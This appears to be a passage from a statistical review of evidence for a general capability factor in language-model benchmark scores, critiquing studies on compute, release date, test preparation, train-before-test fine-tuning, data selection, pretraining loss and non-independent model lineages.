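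Zhu adjusted for release date in a newer, larger sample, the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, and parallel analysis still supported a single factor. The 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the sample is too small to establish that the adjustment weakened the factor. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the fall was larger, at 24.1 points.

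Zhu also found the training compute of 58 models. Among these, adjusting for release date alone lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu concludes that compute adds little after adjusting for date, and suggests that the two variables split the variance they share.

That explanation doesn't work, because the split affects only how much credit each variable gets. What is left over after subtracting both predictions is the same however the credit is divided, and two variables together always remove at least as much variance from a benchmark as one of them alone. A more likely reason is that the share is a ratio, so it can rise even when the first factor gets weaker. Suppose the first factor accounts for 6 of 10 units of common variance, or 60%. If adding compute removes 1 unit from the first factor and 2 from the others,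 the first factor then accounts for 5 of 7 units, or 71%. The mean correlation among the leftovers would be a better measure of what compute adds.

Zhu also predicted scores on benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as GDPval. Release timing and scale explained 46% of the variance in held-out scores, while a model's average on the other benchmarks explained 77%. As in Kearns's study, scores on other benchmarks contained information that the available measures of date and scale did not.

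Adjusting for size and release date requires models that have all been tested on the same benchmarks, and there are few such models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) covers 757 models with known release dates and finds a rank correlation of 0.88 between date and capability. However, its benchmarks cover such different sets of models that its matrix of residual correlations is too sparse for factor analysis.

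### Did the factor weaken in 2024?

Krakauer also calculated the first component separately for two periods. It explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers' designs becoming more specialised, and argues that release date can't explain it because the models within each period were released close together.

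However, the periods differ in length, thirteen months versus six. The earlier one includes both Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models, and GPT-4. By the later period, average scores had risen from 59% to 80%, which left the strongest models less room to outscore the others. A narrower range of capability would weaken the factor even if the abilities were related in the same way.

The whole decline in the first eigenvalue, from 4.57 in the earlier period to 3.87 in the later one, could have occurred because later models differed about half as much in general capability. The two eigenvalues imply mean correlations of about 0.89 and 0.72. In a one-factor model with mean correlation r, the ratio of shared variance to separate variance is r/(1 − r), which is 8.3 for the earlier period and 2.5 for the later one. If the separate variance stayed the same, the shared variance must have fallen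 by about 70%, and its standard deviation by about 45%.

Chance could also explain the difference. If all pairs of benchmarks were equally correlated, and no more so in one period than the other, two random samples of seven models would still differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. Krakauer tests each period against random data and finds a significant first component in both, but this doesn't test whether the two periods differ.

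A further analysis adds models one at a time and finds a significant change in early 2024. As Krakauer acknowledges, successive steps use almost all the same models, and the test can't separate a change in structure from a trend over time. The share drops to 64% in a later period, but that period has only four models.

The later period's share is 77%, the same as the share for all 19 models with the time trend removed. Krakauer takes this match as confirmation, reasoning that both figures measure the factor without the effect of general progress. But the same reasoning applies to the earlier period's 92%. A figure that pools models from both periods should then fall between 77% and 92%, so its exact match with the lower figure may be a coincidence.

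### Why the leftovers correlate negatively

In another analysis, Krakauer subtracted the first component itself from the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the mean was −0.24. Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs between abilities, which the general factor conceals.

A mean close to −0.25 is unavoidable here, however. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so subtracting it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average. As in the example of effective compute, each model's distances from its own average must add up to zero, which forced a correlation of −0.11 among ten benchmarks. For five benchmarks, let each set of distances have variance s², and let the average covariance between two sets be c. The variance of the sum contains five variances and twenty covariances, and it must be zero:

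5s² + 20c = 0, so c/s² = −1/4.

Five tests of one ability that differed only by random error would also produce a mean of −0.25, so the reported −0.24 is not evidence of trade-offs.

Krakauer also argues that the trade-offs are genuine because they persist over time. In an analysis of four benchmarks, the correlations for four of the six pairs had the same sign in both periods. But with four benchmarks the forced mean correlation is −0.33, so most pairs will be negative in any sample. If each pair had a 75% chance of being negative in each period, independently of the other, we would expect 3.75 of the six to match by luck.

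Each pair's difference from −0.25 is more informative. The leftover correlation is +0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond and +0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval, but −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. This suggests two groups of benchmarks, one for difficult reasoning and one for more routine procedures.

The correlations adjusted only for date are a better test of whether strength in one group comes at the expense of the other. GSM8K correlates at 0.90 with HumanEval and at 0.47 with GPQA Diamond, the lowest figure for any pair. Models that were unusually good at school arithmetic for their release date tended to be good at graduate-level science too, though less reliably than at programming. There is no sign of a trade-off, but with only 19 models, the 95% interval for the 0.47 correlation runs from about zero to 0.77, so the link between arithmetic and science could be weak.

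### Compute, date and developer in one regression

Mertens and colleagues control for more variables at once. Their regression for 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025 is

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + β × log compute + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

The dependent variable in the regression is the MMLU-Pro score, corrected for guessing. Release dates are divided into three periods. Ten major developers each have their own effect, and the rest are grouped by the size of their models.

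Large models tend to be recent and to come from large companies, so there is no unique way to divide the explained variance among compute, date and developer. Mertens and colleagues use a Shapley decomposition, which adds the variables in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variance, date alone explains 20%, and together they explain 45%. Compute contributes 40 points if it is added first and 25 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 32.5 points. Date contributes 20 or 5, so its share is 12.5 points. The overlap is divided by convention, so these shares don't measure how much of the variance each variable causes.

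The shares also depend on the sample. Compute explains 32% of the variance across all 809 models but 45% among the 122 from major developers. The effect of compute also varies with model size. Among the major developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute adds 1.10 to the log-odds in the smaller half and only 0.47 in the larger half. An analyst who subtracted one average effect from every model would therefore remove too little among smaller models and too much among larger ones. If other benchmarks follow a similar curve, these errors would be correlated across benchmarks.

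Models from the same developer still differ a lot. After adjusting for compute and period, Mertens and colleagues find that a major developer's model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the developer's 90th percentile. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the ratio is 186. They suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics, which would mean part of the remaining variation is specific to one skill.

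#### The effect of undisclosed compute

For large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues had to rely on LifeArchitect.ai's estimates of parameters and training data, which they describe as very uncertain. When they repeated the analysis without the 16 affected models, compute was still the largest source of improvement at the frontier, but the amount of improvement to explain changed considerably.

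| | With estimated models | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in the last period | GPT-4.5 | DeepSeek V3 |
| Compute relative to Llama 2 70B | About 5,000 times | About 80 times |
| Improvement in log-odds due to compute | 2.9 | 1.5 |

Sixteen models out of 809 are too few to affect the averages much, but they include many of the most capable ones. The estimated growth in compute at the frontier therefore depends heavily on a guess about one model.

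Errors in compute estimates can also look like differences between developers. If the estimates for all of one company's models were ten times too low, the regression would overstate that company's advantage by about 0.79 in log-odds, the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. The estimated advantages of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI over small developers are 0.81, 0.74 and 0.89. These might reflect better methods, but a tenfold error in the compute estimates would produce advantages of about the same size, and the standard errors are almost as large as the advantages.

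#### From one benchmark to a general factor

Mertens and colleagues analyse each benchmark separately, so their results don't show whether a general factor remains. An analyst could test this by correlating the differences between actual and predicted scores across benchmarks. If models that beat their predicted score on MMLU-Pro also tend to beat it on MATH Level 5, the two scores share something that the regression leaves out. Mertens and colleagues have published their data and code, and the Open LLM Leaderboard has scores for the same models on several other benchmarks.

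A positive correlation would still be hard to interpret, because errors in measured compute can make unrelated skills correlate, just as the gaps in parameter count can. Researchers who train the models themselves can avoid this problem because they know exactly how much compute each one used.

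## Experiments that vary compute or equalise preparation

The simplest experiment with known compute is to train models of several sizes with the same recipe. The research group EleutherAI did this with Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight trained on 300 billion tokens from the same collection of text, so compute varies by a factor of about 170. If scores rise with model size, scale must be the cause, because the models don't differ in data, budget or release date.

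Comparing models of different sizes from one family can establish more than a table of released models can, but it still can't distinguish one capability from many separate skills. Scores within such a family also agree less than one might expect, partly because of how benchmarks convert a model's predictions into scores.

### How scoring weakens the link to compute

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced this problem through Pythia and four other families, using multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they correlated models' results with training compute at successive stages of the scoring:

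- the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of all possible text
- that probability as a share of the total for the answers on offer
- accuracy, which counts the question as right only if the correct answer has the largest share

On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability that models assigned to the correct answer correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When that probability was measured as a share of the total assigned to the available answers, only 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75, and the proportion was lower still for accuracy.

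The loss arises because the probabilities that models give to wrong answers fluctuate with scale, in ways that differ from question to question. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 1% and a tempting wrong answer 2%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 9%. The correct answer is four times as probable in the larger model, but its share of the two answers' combined probability falls from 33% to 31%, and both models get the question wrong.

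These fluctuations act like measurement error and lower the correlations between benchmarks. A general factor computed from accuracy can therefore look weak in a model family even when every underlying probability follows compute closely. The models in the study are small and old by current standards, but many benchmarks still use multiple-choice accuracy.

### Test preparation

On some benchmarks, the larger models in a series score no higher than the smaller ones. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) report in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that every Pythia model scores at about the level of guessing on MMLU and GSM8K. They attribute this to a lack of test preparation, meaning that Pythia's training included little material resembling those tasks.

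A developer can prepare a model for a test by adding thousands of other exam questions to the training data. This differs from cheating, where the developer contaminates the test by training the model on the actual test questions. Preparation can also be indirect. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of training text partly by checking which mixtures gave better benchmark scores.

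Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using this equation:

score = guessing level + slope × max(0, log compute − threshold) + θ × newer + error.

The variable "newer" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. The researchers chose that date because developers' reports began to mention such practices at about that time. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same data and estimated θ again. The data consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for the MMLU test and 600,000 mathematics problems for the GSM8K test.

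| Comparison at equal compute | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead over older ones | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same, after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lead of prepared older models over unprepared ones | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The lower half of the table comes from an experiment in which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately created a difference in preparation, using only the older models. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on the task data and compared the copies with the originals. The copies gained a lead similar to that of the newer models, and further fine-tuning of both groups removed it. The experiment shows that preparation alone can produce such a lead, but other factors may also have contributed to the newer models' lead.

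Much of the preparation concerned the format of the questions. In MMLU, the model sees four lettered options and answers with a letter. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are normally scored by taking the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no significant lead on either test under that method, but with lettered options they led by 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed the letters from MMLU, the newer models' lead almost vanished, so they apparently had no more knowledge than older models trained with the same compute. Ilić's very strong factor came from 22 tests, 19 of which were MMLU subjects, so skill with lettered options may account for part of it.

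Preparation can strengthen or weaken a general factor. If developers prepared newer models for both MMLU and GSM8K, those models will lead on both, and the scores will correlate more strongly. With equal numbers of older and newer models, leads of 7 and 19 points add 3.5 × 9.5, or about 33 squared points, to the covariance. Adjusting for release date, as Krakauer and Zhu did, would remove some of this added covariance. But if one developer prepares its models for mathematics and another for trivia, the preparation adds differences specific to each test and weakens the factor.

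With preparation equalised, compute explained nearly all the remaining variation in scores on these two benchmarks. Among the older models, the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variance in MMLU scores before any fine-tuning and 95% after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples. Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 had looked like families of very different quality before fine-tuning, but they fell on nearly the same trend afterwards. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion, which had similar training compute. Controlling for parameter count, as Kearns did, would treat them as models of very different scale.

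### The same fine-tuning before every test

Two benchmarks are too few to extract a general factor. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the procedure to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The models come from six families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi) and have at most 14 billion parameters. The benchmarks cover language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine.

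Before each test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned every model on that benchmark's training questions for up to five passes. They tried three learning rates and tested the version that did best on a separate set of questions. This produced 61 × 24 = 1,464 fine-tuned models. They call the procedure "train-before-test" and describe the result as a model's potential rather than its performance as released.

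They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of models and subtracts the share that two benchmarks put in opposite orders from the share that they put in the same order. A tau of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Here are the main results:

| | As released | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean tau between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Mean tau between NQ-Open (trivia) and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
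| Mean tau between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| First component's share of variance | 70% | 86% |
| Second component's share | 13% | 7% |

A tau of 0.52 means two benchmarks rank about 76% of model pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.76 means they do so for about 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Benchmarks from different categories agreed almost as well as those from the same category.

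Zhang and colleagues describe the table of scores after fine-tuning as essentially rank one, meaning that one number per model and one weight per benchmark can nearly reproduce it. Parallel analysis, which keeps components whose eigenvalues exceed those from random data, would support a change from two components to one. With 24 standardised tests, the second component's eigenvalue is 0.13 × 24, or 3.1, before fine-tuning and 1.7 after, while random scores for 61 models would give roughly 2.

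Some of the improvement probably comes from more accurate measurement. Scores near the level of guessing are mostly noise, and fine-tuning lifts weak models above that level. Showing the models five worked examples in the prompt, with no training, raised the mean tau from 0.52 to 0.61, more than a third of the way to 0.76. Differences in familiarity with the format therefore account for a good part of the disagreement between benchmarks.

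The choice of benchmarks also favoured a strong factor. Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve on them with fine-tuning. They dropped another because its original ranking correlated negatively with those of 23 other benchmarks, and they attribute this to an unusual prompt. They may well be right, but removing the benchmark that fits worst raises the average agreement whatever the cause.

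Equal fine-tuning also removes differences that a user would care about. If a developer has taught a model a lot of mathematics, the model is better at mathematics, and fine-tuning other models on mathematics before the test hides this. The 86% describes how well models do after training for each test. The 70% is the better estimate for the same models as people download them.

### Common potential or leftover scale

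Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single hidden factor dominates a model's potential, and that the smaller components seen before fine-tuning may reflect exposure to particular tasks. The dominant factor may simply be scale. If fine-tuning removes most of what made models differ from test to test, the largest remaining difference is scale, which raises all the scores.

They plot the first component against compute and note a positive relationship, but their main analysis doesn't adjust for size or compute. An appendix ranks all 61 models on the component and gives the training compute of 37 of them, from about 1.3 × 10²⁰ to 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Across those 37, the rank correlation between the component and compute works out at 0.97.

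That figure allows a rough estimate of what would remain at equal compute. A first component of 86% on 24 tests implies a mean correlation of (0.86 × 24 − 1)/23, or 0.85. If compute correlates with the factor at 0.97, it explains about 0.97² × 0.85, or 80%, of the variance on a typical test. The formula from the age example then gives

(0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25.

This calculation treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one and applies the figure for 37 models to all 61. Changing the 0.97 by 0.01 in either direction moves the result between about 0.2 and 0.3. Even so, the calculation suggests that the near-perfect single dimension would become weaker than the general factor among children of the same age, which alone makes two typical subtests correlate at about 0.33.

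The only control for size in the study groups models by parameter count and recalculates the agreement within each group.

| Parameters (billions) | Tau as released | Tau after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Agreement after fine-tuning is lower in every group than in the full sample. Zhang and colleagues expected this, because restricting size removes the main difference between the models. But agreement is still positive in every group, and fine-tuning raises it each time, which supports the idea of a common potential beyond size.

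But models with similar parameter counts can differ a lot in training compute. The group with 6 to 7 billion parameters contains Pythia 6.9B and four Yi models, which used roughly nine to eleven times as much compute as Pythia. If Pythia came last on every benchmark and the Yi models finished in random order, the benchmarks would always agree on the order of four of the ten pairs of models, those that include Pythia. Agreements and disagreements on the other six pairs would cancel out on average, giving a tau of 0.40. The reported value is 0.42, so one undertrained model could account for almost all the agreement in that group. The group under 1 billion parameters controls for size less well, since its largest model has about eleven times as many parameters as its smallest.

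Results within families point the same way.

| Family | Tau as released | Tau after fine-tuning | First component as released | First component after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.25 | 0.88 | 61% | 89% |
| Qwen | 0.57 | 0.79 | 74% | 93% |
| Gemma | 0.43 | 0.77 | 58% | 92% |
| Llama | 0.51 | 0.65 | 69% | 90% |
| Yi | 0.25 | 0.30 | 48% | 67% |

Pythia and Yi showed the same agreement before equal preparation but very different agreement after it. Compute varies by a factor of 170 in Pythia and by less than two in Yi, which Zhang and colleagues suggest is the likely reason for Yi's low figure. The Pythia models share their data and differ only in size, so their agreement of 0.88 can't reflect any difference in potential that is independent of scale. In Yi, where scale hardly varies, there was little agreement after equal preparation. But a family of seven similar models is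 a hard test, because random error can easily reorder nearly equal models.

Compute doesn't fully determine a model's rank on the first component. Gemma 7B ranks just above Llama 3 8B although Llama was trained with more than twice the compute, so something about Gemma's data or design helped it across many tests.

Zhang and colleagues offer perplexity as evidence that fine-tuning revealed a property the models already had. They measured how well each model predicted Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and summaries of scientific papers, all from 2025 and too recent to be in any model's training data. They left out the Gemma models because the software measured their perplexity unreliably. Among the base models, perplexity before fine-tuning agreed with benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at an average tau of 0.78. Fine-tuning alone can't explain that agreement. But perplexity also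 improves with compute, so the result doesn't distinguish a common potential from scale.

In the plain-language account *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang leaves open what the factor is, saying that scale correlates strongly with it but that data quality, architecture and optimisation also matter. The factor could reflect both scale and a common potential if models acquire that potential through scale. The experiment gives good evidence that unequal preparation was hiding a strong shared dimension, but much weaker evidence that this dimension is anything other than scale.

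### Fixed compute, different data

Another kind of experiment holds compute constant and changes the training text. If better text raised a single general capability, models trained on it would score higher on every test, including tests that have little to do with the text.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 versions of the training data, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three runs of each combination. Some versions came from different collections of web text, and others left out code or kept only documents that a filter rated highly. Each model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so fully trained models of the same size had used the same compute.

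Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small experiments can identify the best data for a large model. On average over ten benchmarks, the better of two datasets at 150 million parameters was also the better one at 1 billion about 80% of the time. Data therefore has a fairly stable effect separate from compute. Some benchmarks were much easier to predict than others. Experiments with a hundred-thousandth of the compute were informative for ARC Easy, a simpler set of science questions, but almost nothing short of the full run helped for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

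An average over ten benchmarks can't show whether a dataset that helps with science also helps with common sense. The 25 models of the largest size would make a good sample for a factor analysis, since they differ in data but not in scale. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) varies the data more sharply. The method scores documents from the web by their similarity to a benchmark's example questions and keeps the top 10% of the text. In one experiment, the researchers did this separately for ten benchmarks and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens of each selection. The ten models thus had equal compute. These are some of their scores:

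| Data chosen to match | ARC Easy | MMLU | PIQA | TriviaQA | Lambada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 81.1 | 48.1 | 81.0 | 25.7 | 63.2 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 78.6 | 53.0 | 74.1 | 25.3 | 59.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 75.3 | 27.0 | 82.6 | 17.3 | 65.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 76.6 | 42.2 | 75.1 | 48.8 | 67.0 |
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 63.7 | 26.2 | 74.4 | 25.5 | 75.5 |

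Choosing training text to suit one test mostly raised scores on that test and similar ones. Text chosen for ARC Easy also raised MMLU scores, but models trained on text chosen for PIQA or Lambada scored close to 25% on MMLU, the level expected from guessing. The model trained for TriviaQA answered nearly twice as many trivia questions correctly as the one trained for MMLU, even though both tests draw heavily on factual knowledge.

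The full set of scores shows no positive manifold. Of the 45 correlations between the ten benchmarks across these models, 22 are positive and 23 are negative, and the mean is 0.03. ARC Easy correlates at 0.95 with another science test but at −0.78 with Lambada. The first component still explains about 47% of the variance, because its weights on the science and exam tests have the opposite sign to its weights on Lambada and WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. A large first component is evidence of a general factor only if all its weights have the same sign.

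The design makes trade-offs likely. Each model was limited to 140 billion training tokens, so more science text meant less of something else, and nobody would normally train a model for a single benchmark. The result shows that, at equal compute, one model can be better than another at one skill and worse at a second, but it doesn't show that this happens among models whose developers want them to be good at everything.

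The same study also trained nine models of the same size on broader selections of text, using 1.4 trillion tokens each. The mean correlation between the same ten benchmarks is about 0.31 across these models, so a modest general factor appears at equal compute. The estimate is shaky because it comes from only nine models, and two of them trained on text chosen to match all ten benchmarks, which would raise the correlations even if the skills were unrelated. The contrast with 0.03 shows how much the correlation depends on which datasets are in the sample.

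The researchers also tested models on 39 other benchmarks, which helps to separate general improvement from preparation for the original ten. They compared the model trained on text matched to those ten with one trained on DCLM-Baseline, an established selection of high-quality web text.

| Training text, from one web collection | Average on the ten target benchmarks | Average on 39 others |
|---|---|---|
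| Matched to the ten benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Matching the training data to the target benchmarks raised scores on those benchmarks by 1.7 points and lowered scores on the rest by 2.1. The ten targets cover science, common sense, trivia and language, so an analyst who used only those would have concluded that the matched model was more capable in general. A factor computed from a small, popular set of benchmarks may partly measure how closely developers' training data resembles those benchmarks.

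Preparation for many tests carried over to new ones. Choosing text to match the 39 other benchmarks raised the average on the original ten to 60.9, against 56.0 with unfiltered text, at the smaller amount of training. Going from one target benchmark to five brought little improvement, but adding more after that helped steadily. The gains could come from a shared capability, or from a wider range of targets bringing in more text that happens to help on each new test.

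Effective compute is also hard to express as a single number because the gain from data selection varies by benchmark. Compared with unfiltered text, matched data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10.4 on ARC Easy but by only 1.8 on WinoGrande. Adjusting by the average multiplier, 4.7, would greatly understate the gain on ARC Easy and greatly overstate it on WinoGrande.

### Pretraining loss as the common cause

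Compute and data both affect a model by changing how well it predicts text, so pretraining loss could be the common cause behind the general factor, with scale as only one way to lower it. Pachocki argues for using perplexity to compare developers' models. If loss were the only cause, models with equal loss should be equally capable apart from random error, regardless of training compute.

The loss has to be measured on the same text for every model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* notes that easier training text gives a lower loss whether or not the model is any better. OpenAI did this for 13 of its models, using one fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Anthropic has published a similar curve, but each company used its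 own code, so only the trends can be compared between the companies.

Among base models with equal preparation, loss tracks benchmark rankings well. In the train-before-test study, perplexity rankings agreed with benchmark rankings at 0.74 after all models had the same fine-tuning, compared with 0.48 without it. The 0.74 was almost as high as the agreement among the benchmarks themselves. Perplexity thus behaves much like another test of the same factor. We would expect this if perplexity caused the factor, but also if compute separately lowered the loss and raised the scores.

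Differences in later training break the relationship, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 suggested, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, gives its figures for these two models and two others from OpenAI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
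| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but different scores on the index, with o1 between the other two. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140. Loss therefore can't be the only cause of differences in the index, and controlling for it would leave in any contribution from reinforcement learning.

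Ivanov's estimate is consistent with this. It puts progress at a fixed perplexity at about half the rate of the best open models, although the 95% interval runs from 35% to 75% of that rate. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or a mixture of training text, so the choice of text is unlikely to explain it.

Kaplan objects to capping loss as a way of slowing AI development because loss omits reinforcement learning, developers can shift it by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation, and a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Shifts in loss that are unrelated to ability also make it a worse statistical control, because controlling for it will adjust too little for some models and too much for others. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four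 limits that Pachocki's own article acknowledges, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the omission of advances outside pretraining.

None of these equal-loss comparisons tests whether a general factor remains, because they report a single index per model, which treats ability as one dimension. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 could reflect better reasoning on every kind of problem, or large gains in mathematics and coding with little change elsewhere. To tell which, an analyst would need separate benchmark scores for many models with equal loss but different reinforcement learning.

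## Model families and the number of independent cases

A factor describes how the members of a population differ, so any claim about a general factor must be read with its population in mind. A factor found across fine-tuned versions of one base model can only reflect what fine-tuning changes, while one found across base models from many developers can also reflect compute, training text and design. The two may therefore be different factors, even though both describe differences among language models.

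Psychologists can usually define their population, such as French children aged eight or nine, and draw a sample from it. Kearns gives three reasons to doubt that language models form a population in this sense. First, selective release creates survivorship bias. Second, the set of models changes much faster than human abilities do, so a factor found one year may not reappear the next. Third, models, unlike people, have design parameters, such as parameter count, that anyone can look up and that strongly influence scores on most tasks.

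A factor can still be a valid summary of a table of scores, but problems arise when an analyst uses the table to draw conclusions about other models. Kearns's sample contains every entry on the Open LLM Leaderboard with complete results, so its make-up depends on which base models people chose to fine-tune and submit. Kearns notes that even the weakest correlation, 0.11, is statistically significant because the sample is so large. That is true if the 4,395 models are independent, but a correlation of 0.11 would not be significant if they carried only as much information as 300 independent models.

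### Counting independent models

Fine-tuned versions of one base model are similar because they share all of its pretraining, and versions that differ only in a few settings are even more alike. If a dataset contained 20 distinct models and 29 near-copies of each, it would have 600 rows but only about 20 independent cases.

A standard formula gives the size of the problem. Suppose n models fall into lineages of m models each. Let ρ be the within-lineage similarity, which is the correlation between the scores of two models picked from the same lineage. It is also the share of the variance in scores that lies between lineages. If scores have variance σ², the average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. In a lineage, each model also shares a covariance of ρσ² with its m − 1 relatives, which raises the variance of the average to

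(σ²/n)(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The average is therefore only as precise as one from a smaller number of independent models, the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 600 models in 20 lineages of 30 and a similarity of 0.8, this is 600/24.2, or about 25.

Adding more fine-tuned versions of the same base models barely increases the effective sample size. With 300 models in each lineage, the table would have 6,000 rows but an effective sample size of only 25. Adding 20 new lineages of 30 models each to the original 600 models would double it to 50. Uneven lineages reduce the effective sample size. If one lineage had 315 of the 600 models and the other 19 had 15 each, a simple average would be about as precise as one from four independent models, because models derived from a single base model would dominate the average.

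The formula applies to an average score. For the correlation between two unrelated tests, the similarity is instead the product of the two tests' similarities, here 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which gives an effective sample size of about 31. With a sample that small, chance alone could produce correlations of up to about ±0.35 between unrelated skills, compared with a range rarely beyond ±0.08 for 600 independent models.

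This also affects parallel analysis, which many of the surveys used to choose the number of factors. With ten unrelated tests and 600 independent models, random data has a largest eigenvalue of roughly 1.2. If the 600 models came from 20 lineages, the largest eigenvalue would be about 2 even if the skills were unrelated, and the analyst would report a factor that arose by chance.

### Imprecision and bias

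The problem described so far affects only precision. An estimate from related models is noisier than it looks, but not systematically too high or too low. An analyst can get accurate margins of error by resampling whole lineages instead of single models.

Differences between lineages can also bias the estimate if the analyst wants to know how skills relate among models built on the same base. The covariance splits as it did for children of different ages, with lineages in place of age groups. Let B be the correlation between lineages' average scores on two tests and W the correlation among models of one lineage. If the similarity is ρ on both tests, the correlation in the pooled table is

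r = ρB + (1 − ρ)W.

With ρ = 0.8 and B = 0.9, the pooled correlation is 0.82 if W is 0.5, 0.72 if W is zero and 0.62 if W is −0.5. All three are clearly positive, even though in the last case the fine-tuned versions within a lineage that do better on one test tend to do worse on the other. A larger table of the same kind would only make the pooled estimate more precise. To find W, the analyst has to subtract each lineage's average first.

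### Removing near-duplicates

Some researchers try to restore independence by deleting models that are too alike. Ilić and Gignac describe a continuum of uniqueness, from new designs trained from scratch, through fine-tuned and merged models, to outright clones. They began with 3,862 leaderboard entries and cut them down in stages:

| Step | Models left |
|---|---|
| Downloaded in March 2024 | 3,862 |
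| Removed models in tight clusters of near-identical results | 2,680 |
| Removed models that had vanished from the site three months later, and one duplicate name | 2,415 |
| Removed models with similar names and equal parameter counts | 591 |

In the last step, they treated two models of equal size as duplicates if one model's name could be turned into the other's with 20 or fewer single-character edits.

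Names don't reliably show whether two models share a base model. NeuralHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B and H4rmoniousAnthea both descend from Mistral 7B, but the rule doesn't count them as duplicates because their full names on the site are more than 20 edits apart. The rule also counts any two models of equal size as duplicates if their names are under 20 characters, even if different developers trained them from scratch, because the number of edits can't exceed the length of the longer name.

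Clustering by scores has a similar weakness. It removes unrelated models that happen to score alike and keeps siblings whose scores diverged through fine-tuning. Many siblings probably remained after both steps, since the median model in the final sample has 7.24 billion parameters, exactly the size of Mistral 7B.

Ilić and Gignac got very similar results from the 2,415 models, the 591, and an intermediate set of 1,599 that they chose by judgement. This is good evidence that exact copies did not create their general factor. The comparison doesn't test the effect of shared base models, because all three samples contain many models descended from the same base models. In the example of 20 lineages, keeping only eight models from each would leave 160 rows and an effective sample size of 24, almost the same as before.

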